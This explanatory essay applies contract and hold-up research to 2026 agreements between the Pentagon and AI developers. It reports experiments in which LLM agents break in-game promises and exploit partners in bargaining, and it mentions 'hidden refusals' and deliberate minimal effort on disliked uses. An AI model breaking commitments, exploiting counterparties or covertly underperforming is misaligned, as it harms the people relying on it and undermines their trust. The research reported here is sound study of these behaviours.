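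The measured renegotiation rate also depends on how long researchers follow the projects. The Global Infrastructure Hub found that only 48 of 146 projects (33%) that secured funding between 2005 and 2015 had been renegotiated. But just 50 of the projects had been running for more than eight years, so in many there had been little time for problems to arise. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 were only about six months old by November, so their survival so far is little evidence of how they will end.

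### When do states seize an industry?

Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied nationalisations of oil companies around the world between 1960 and 2006 in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011). They found that governments were more likely to seize the industry when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In the obsolescing bargain, a company becomes vulnerable after it has invested, and their result helps to explain when the government acts.

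In one theory, a government may seize an oil company even though it will run the wells less efficiently. Suppose a company produces 10 barrels and pays the government a fixed 40, while the government could produce only 6 barrels. Seizure would bring the government 30 at a price of 5, so it would keep the contract, but at a price of 10 seizure would bring 60, so it would take the wells. If the contract had instead given the government 65% of revenue, it would have received 32.5 at the low price and 65 at the high one, and seizure would have brought it less at any price.

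A usage restriction works like the fixed payment. As the model becomes more useful, especially in a war, the government gains more by ignoring the restriction, but its reward for respecting it stays the same. A developer could reduce the temptation by offering more in an emergency, such as extra computing capacity or engineers on call, as long as the government respects the restriction.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) identifies two limits to the comparison with oil. Foreign oil companies wanted a resource under the host country's land, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Oil can also be extracted only where it is found, whereas AI companies say that any country can "grow" AI.

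Yew and colleagues focus on countries that buy "sovereign" data centres and models from foreign companies. They compare these countries with Middle Eastern states in the 20th century, where American and British oil companies held exclusive rights over land and challenged the state's control of its own territory. They think buyers of sovereign AI could become vulnerable in similar ways. They argue from history and do not estimate how often promises are broken, but their comparison illustrates how a state can own a data centre and still depend on the company that supplies what runs in it.

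### Do people keep promises that nobody enforces?

In the basic hold-up model, a promise that nobody can enforce is worthless. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson tested this in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004). One player decided whether to invest, and a partner could then try to take most of the proceeds. The players' messages to each other were not binding, but both promises and threats reduced hold-up. Investors relied on their own threats as much as on their partners' promises, although the promises were more credible. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain that people who want to be fair have another reason to keep a promise to share, but are less willing to carry out a threat to punish.

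In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg designed a game in which players couldn't be certain that a promise had been broken. Player A could either take $5 and leave player B with $5, or trust B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A ended up with nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had cheated or the draw had been unlucky.

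Without messages, 44% of the Bs cooperated. When B could first send A a written message, 67% did, and the share of As who trusted B rose from 56% to 74%. Cooperation was worth $10 to A on average, so trusting B earned A about $4.40 on average without messages, less than the safe $5 A could take instead, and about $6.70 with them. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to the guilt people feel when they disappoint someone who expects better of them.

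A developer that can't see how the Pentagon uses its model is in much the same position as player A in the experiment. A third of the players in role B cheated even when they could write to their partners. Guilt also works best when the person who made the promise is the one tempted to break it, and an official who takes office in 2029 may feel little guilt about breaking a promise that somebody else made in 2026.

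*Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (Kuno, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12,451 listings of one type of used iPhone on Mercari, a Japanese website for second-hand goods. Buyers haggled in public comments, but nothing obliged them to pay after the seller agreed to their price, and they walked away from 37.4% of accepted offers. Buyers who had pledged to pay immediately were 8.9 percentage points less likely to walk away. Sellers seem to have known this, because they were 26.8 percentage points more likely to accept an offer that came with a pledge than one at the same discount without it.

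The pledge probably works more as a signal than as a binding commitment. In Kuno's model, the buyers who most want the phone choose to stop looking for another one, so the seller can identify them by the pledge. Kuno also estimated that if no buyer could keep searching while bargaining, the total benefit would rise by about 138 yen per listing, roughly 1% of the average price, but sellers would raise their prices and buyers would be worse off. A government that promised not to look for a second source could expect its supplier to raise prices too.

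### Can a binding contract do harm?

Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder compared rigid and flexible contracts in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). A rigid contract fixed the price in advance. A flexible one set a range, and the buyer picked a price within it after learning the seller's costs. In theory, flexible contracts should be better, because a rigid price sometimes makes trade impossible when costs turn out to be high. But sellers delivered poor quality about a quarter of the time under flexible contracts, even though it cost them money, and much less often under rigid ones. They concluded that people treat the contract as a statement of what they are entitled to, so a seller who had hoped for the top of the range feels cheated by the bottom.

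An "any lawful use" term is flexible in this sense, because the government decides later which lawful uses it wants. If a developer's engineers expected office work and intelligence analysis, they might respond to a use they dislike by doing the minimum, and the Pentagon would struggle to detect this. A short list of agreed uses would cause fewer disappointments, but some useful work would have to wait for an amendment.

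In two experiments reported in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people whose partners cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract, and their trust fell when it was no longer available. People who had used non-binding contracts were more likely to credit their partner's character, and their trust lasted better.

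This is a weak argument against penalties, since a developer doesn't need to trust an agency on matters that a penalty covers well. The argument matters more for what the contract leaves out. If an agency has respected a restriction only because of an audit, the developer can infer little from its record about how it will behave on a network auditors can't enter.

### AI agents as bargainers

Two experiments from 2026 put AI agents in similar games. They test how the mechanism works between players who follow their instructions closely, not between governments, which have laws, voters and departments that want different things.

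*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* reports on 1,440 games played by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The table compares the results for four types of contract with those of an earlier experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, in which people played for the same figures in euros instead of thousands of dollars.

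| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | People: share of pairs in which the seller adapted | AI agents: same share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | The buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | The buyer pays $15,000 or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option with renegotiation | The buyer pays $15,000 or names another price | 67.2% | 0% |

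An option without renegotiation protects the seller because the buyer gains $7,000 by paying for the adapted product and nothing by refusing. If the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can offer almost nothing and keep nearly the whole $22,000. The AI sellers predicted this every time, and their predictions were accurate, since AI buyers who were told that the seller had already adapted the product never offered more than $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the sellers' choices.

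People were much less ruthless or less far-sighted, and a promise the buyer could escape still raised investment from 41.5% to 67.2%. Hoppe and Schmitz think the option's price gave both sides an idea of what was fair. The fixed price did worst among people, partly because some pairs never signed. It also gave the seller no reason to adapt, since the payment was the same either way.

Most US government contracts resemble the option with renegotiation, because officials can end them and make a new offer. To match the version that worked best, the Pentagon would have to promise that if it rejected the agreed terms, it would not deal with that developer again on different terms. It would hardly want to keep that promise if it needed the developer's next model. Agencies and companies that let AI agents negotiate for them might also lose whatever protection human decency now gives them.

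Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let agents write their own contracts. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. A player earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it had left. Players often needed chips that their partner held, so they promised to give up chips for each other's later moves. A player who broke such a promise kept a chip worth 5 points.

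Across six models, players failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some players failed because they had run out of the right chips. The researchers then let the players agree before the game on which squares each would pay for. In one version, a computer program carried out the agreement automatically. In another, the contract was in ordinary language, and a separate AI model decided before each move whether it applied.

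On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. Both contracts covered about the same number of squares, and usually neither covered all the squares the players needed. Under the ordinary-language contract, players made half as many extra deals to fill the gap, and often refused one, saying they already had a contract. A vague agreement can therefore be worse than none if it makes both sides think they have settled more than they have.

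Most of the models were small, or old by late 2026. Nearly all of them played each board only once, and no player met the same partner again. The result is still a good reason to be wary of contract wording such as OpenAI's ban on "intentional" domestic surveillance, which each side could believe had settled the matter in its favour.

### What do AI companies want from a defence customer?

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) draws on a survey of American companies whose AI products might have military uses. Bowne invited 370 companies, and 111 completed the survey, most of them small businesses. He also interviewed senior staff at 15 companies.

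About 76% of respondents had a positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, and the same share at least somewhat trusted it to use AI ethically. About 65% were at least somewhat comfortable with lethal uses of their products, while 11% were uncomfortable. But about 88% agreed that competing for a Pentagon contract took more time and effort than competing for a commercial one, and 71% disagreed that the Pentagon contract's terms were easy to understand. More than four in five considered quick awards and the right to negotiate over intellectual property very or extremely important.

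These answers suggest most companies worried more about what they would have to spend before the Pentagon paid them than about what it would do with their products. This spending also creates a hold-up problem, because a company can't recover the cost of a bid or special accounting systems if the deal changes or never happens.

The survey probably makes companies look keener than they were. Participants volunteered, companies with strong objections may have ignored the invitation, and Bowne told everyone he worked for the department. He also finished the thesis three years before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, so a company that trusted the Pentagon in 2022 had not yet seen what could happen to a supplier that refused a new term.

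### Which conditions recur, and do they hold here?

Promises held better when somebody outside the deal could enforce them. The automatic contract helped AI agents, and a regulator mattered in Latin America. US developers have only partial outside enforcement, since the courts have protected Anthropic slowly and incompletely. Foreign customers of American models have even less. The government relies less on courts in dealing with a developer, because it can exclude the company first and defend the decision later.

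Some breaches, such as withdrawal without notice, are obvious, but forbidden surveillance and hidden refusals are not. The experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg suggests that many people keep promises even when a breach would be hidden, but few defence officials or company lawyers would want to rely on promises that are kept only two times in three.

Governments and developers deal with each other repeatedly, because each new model gives them a reason to. The coal contracts suggest that a shared history can replace some written protection. But Latin American governments and companies also expected to work together for decades, and they still renegotiated most of the water contracts. A long relationship seems more likely to keep the two sides talking than to preserve the original terms.

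Balanced dependence is the condition that governments and frontier developers meet least well. When one player in the board game could reach the goal alone, the automatic contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but had no measurable effect on the stronger player's, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. The Pentagon can hurt even a company of Anthropic's size far more than the company can hurt it. Smaller companies are more exposed, since a quarter of those in Bowne's survey earned at least 70% of their revenue from the Pentagon. Most foreign governments, however, depend more on American developers than the developers depend on them.
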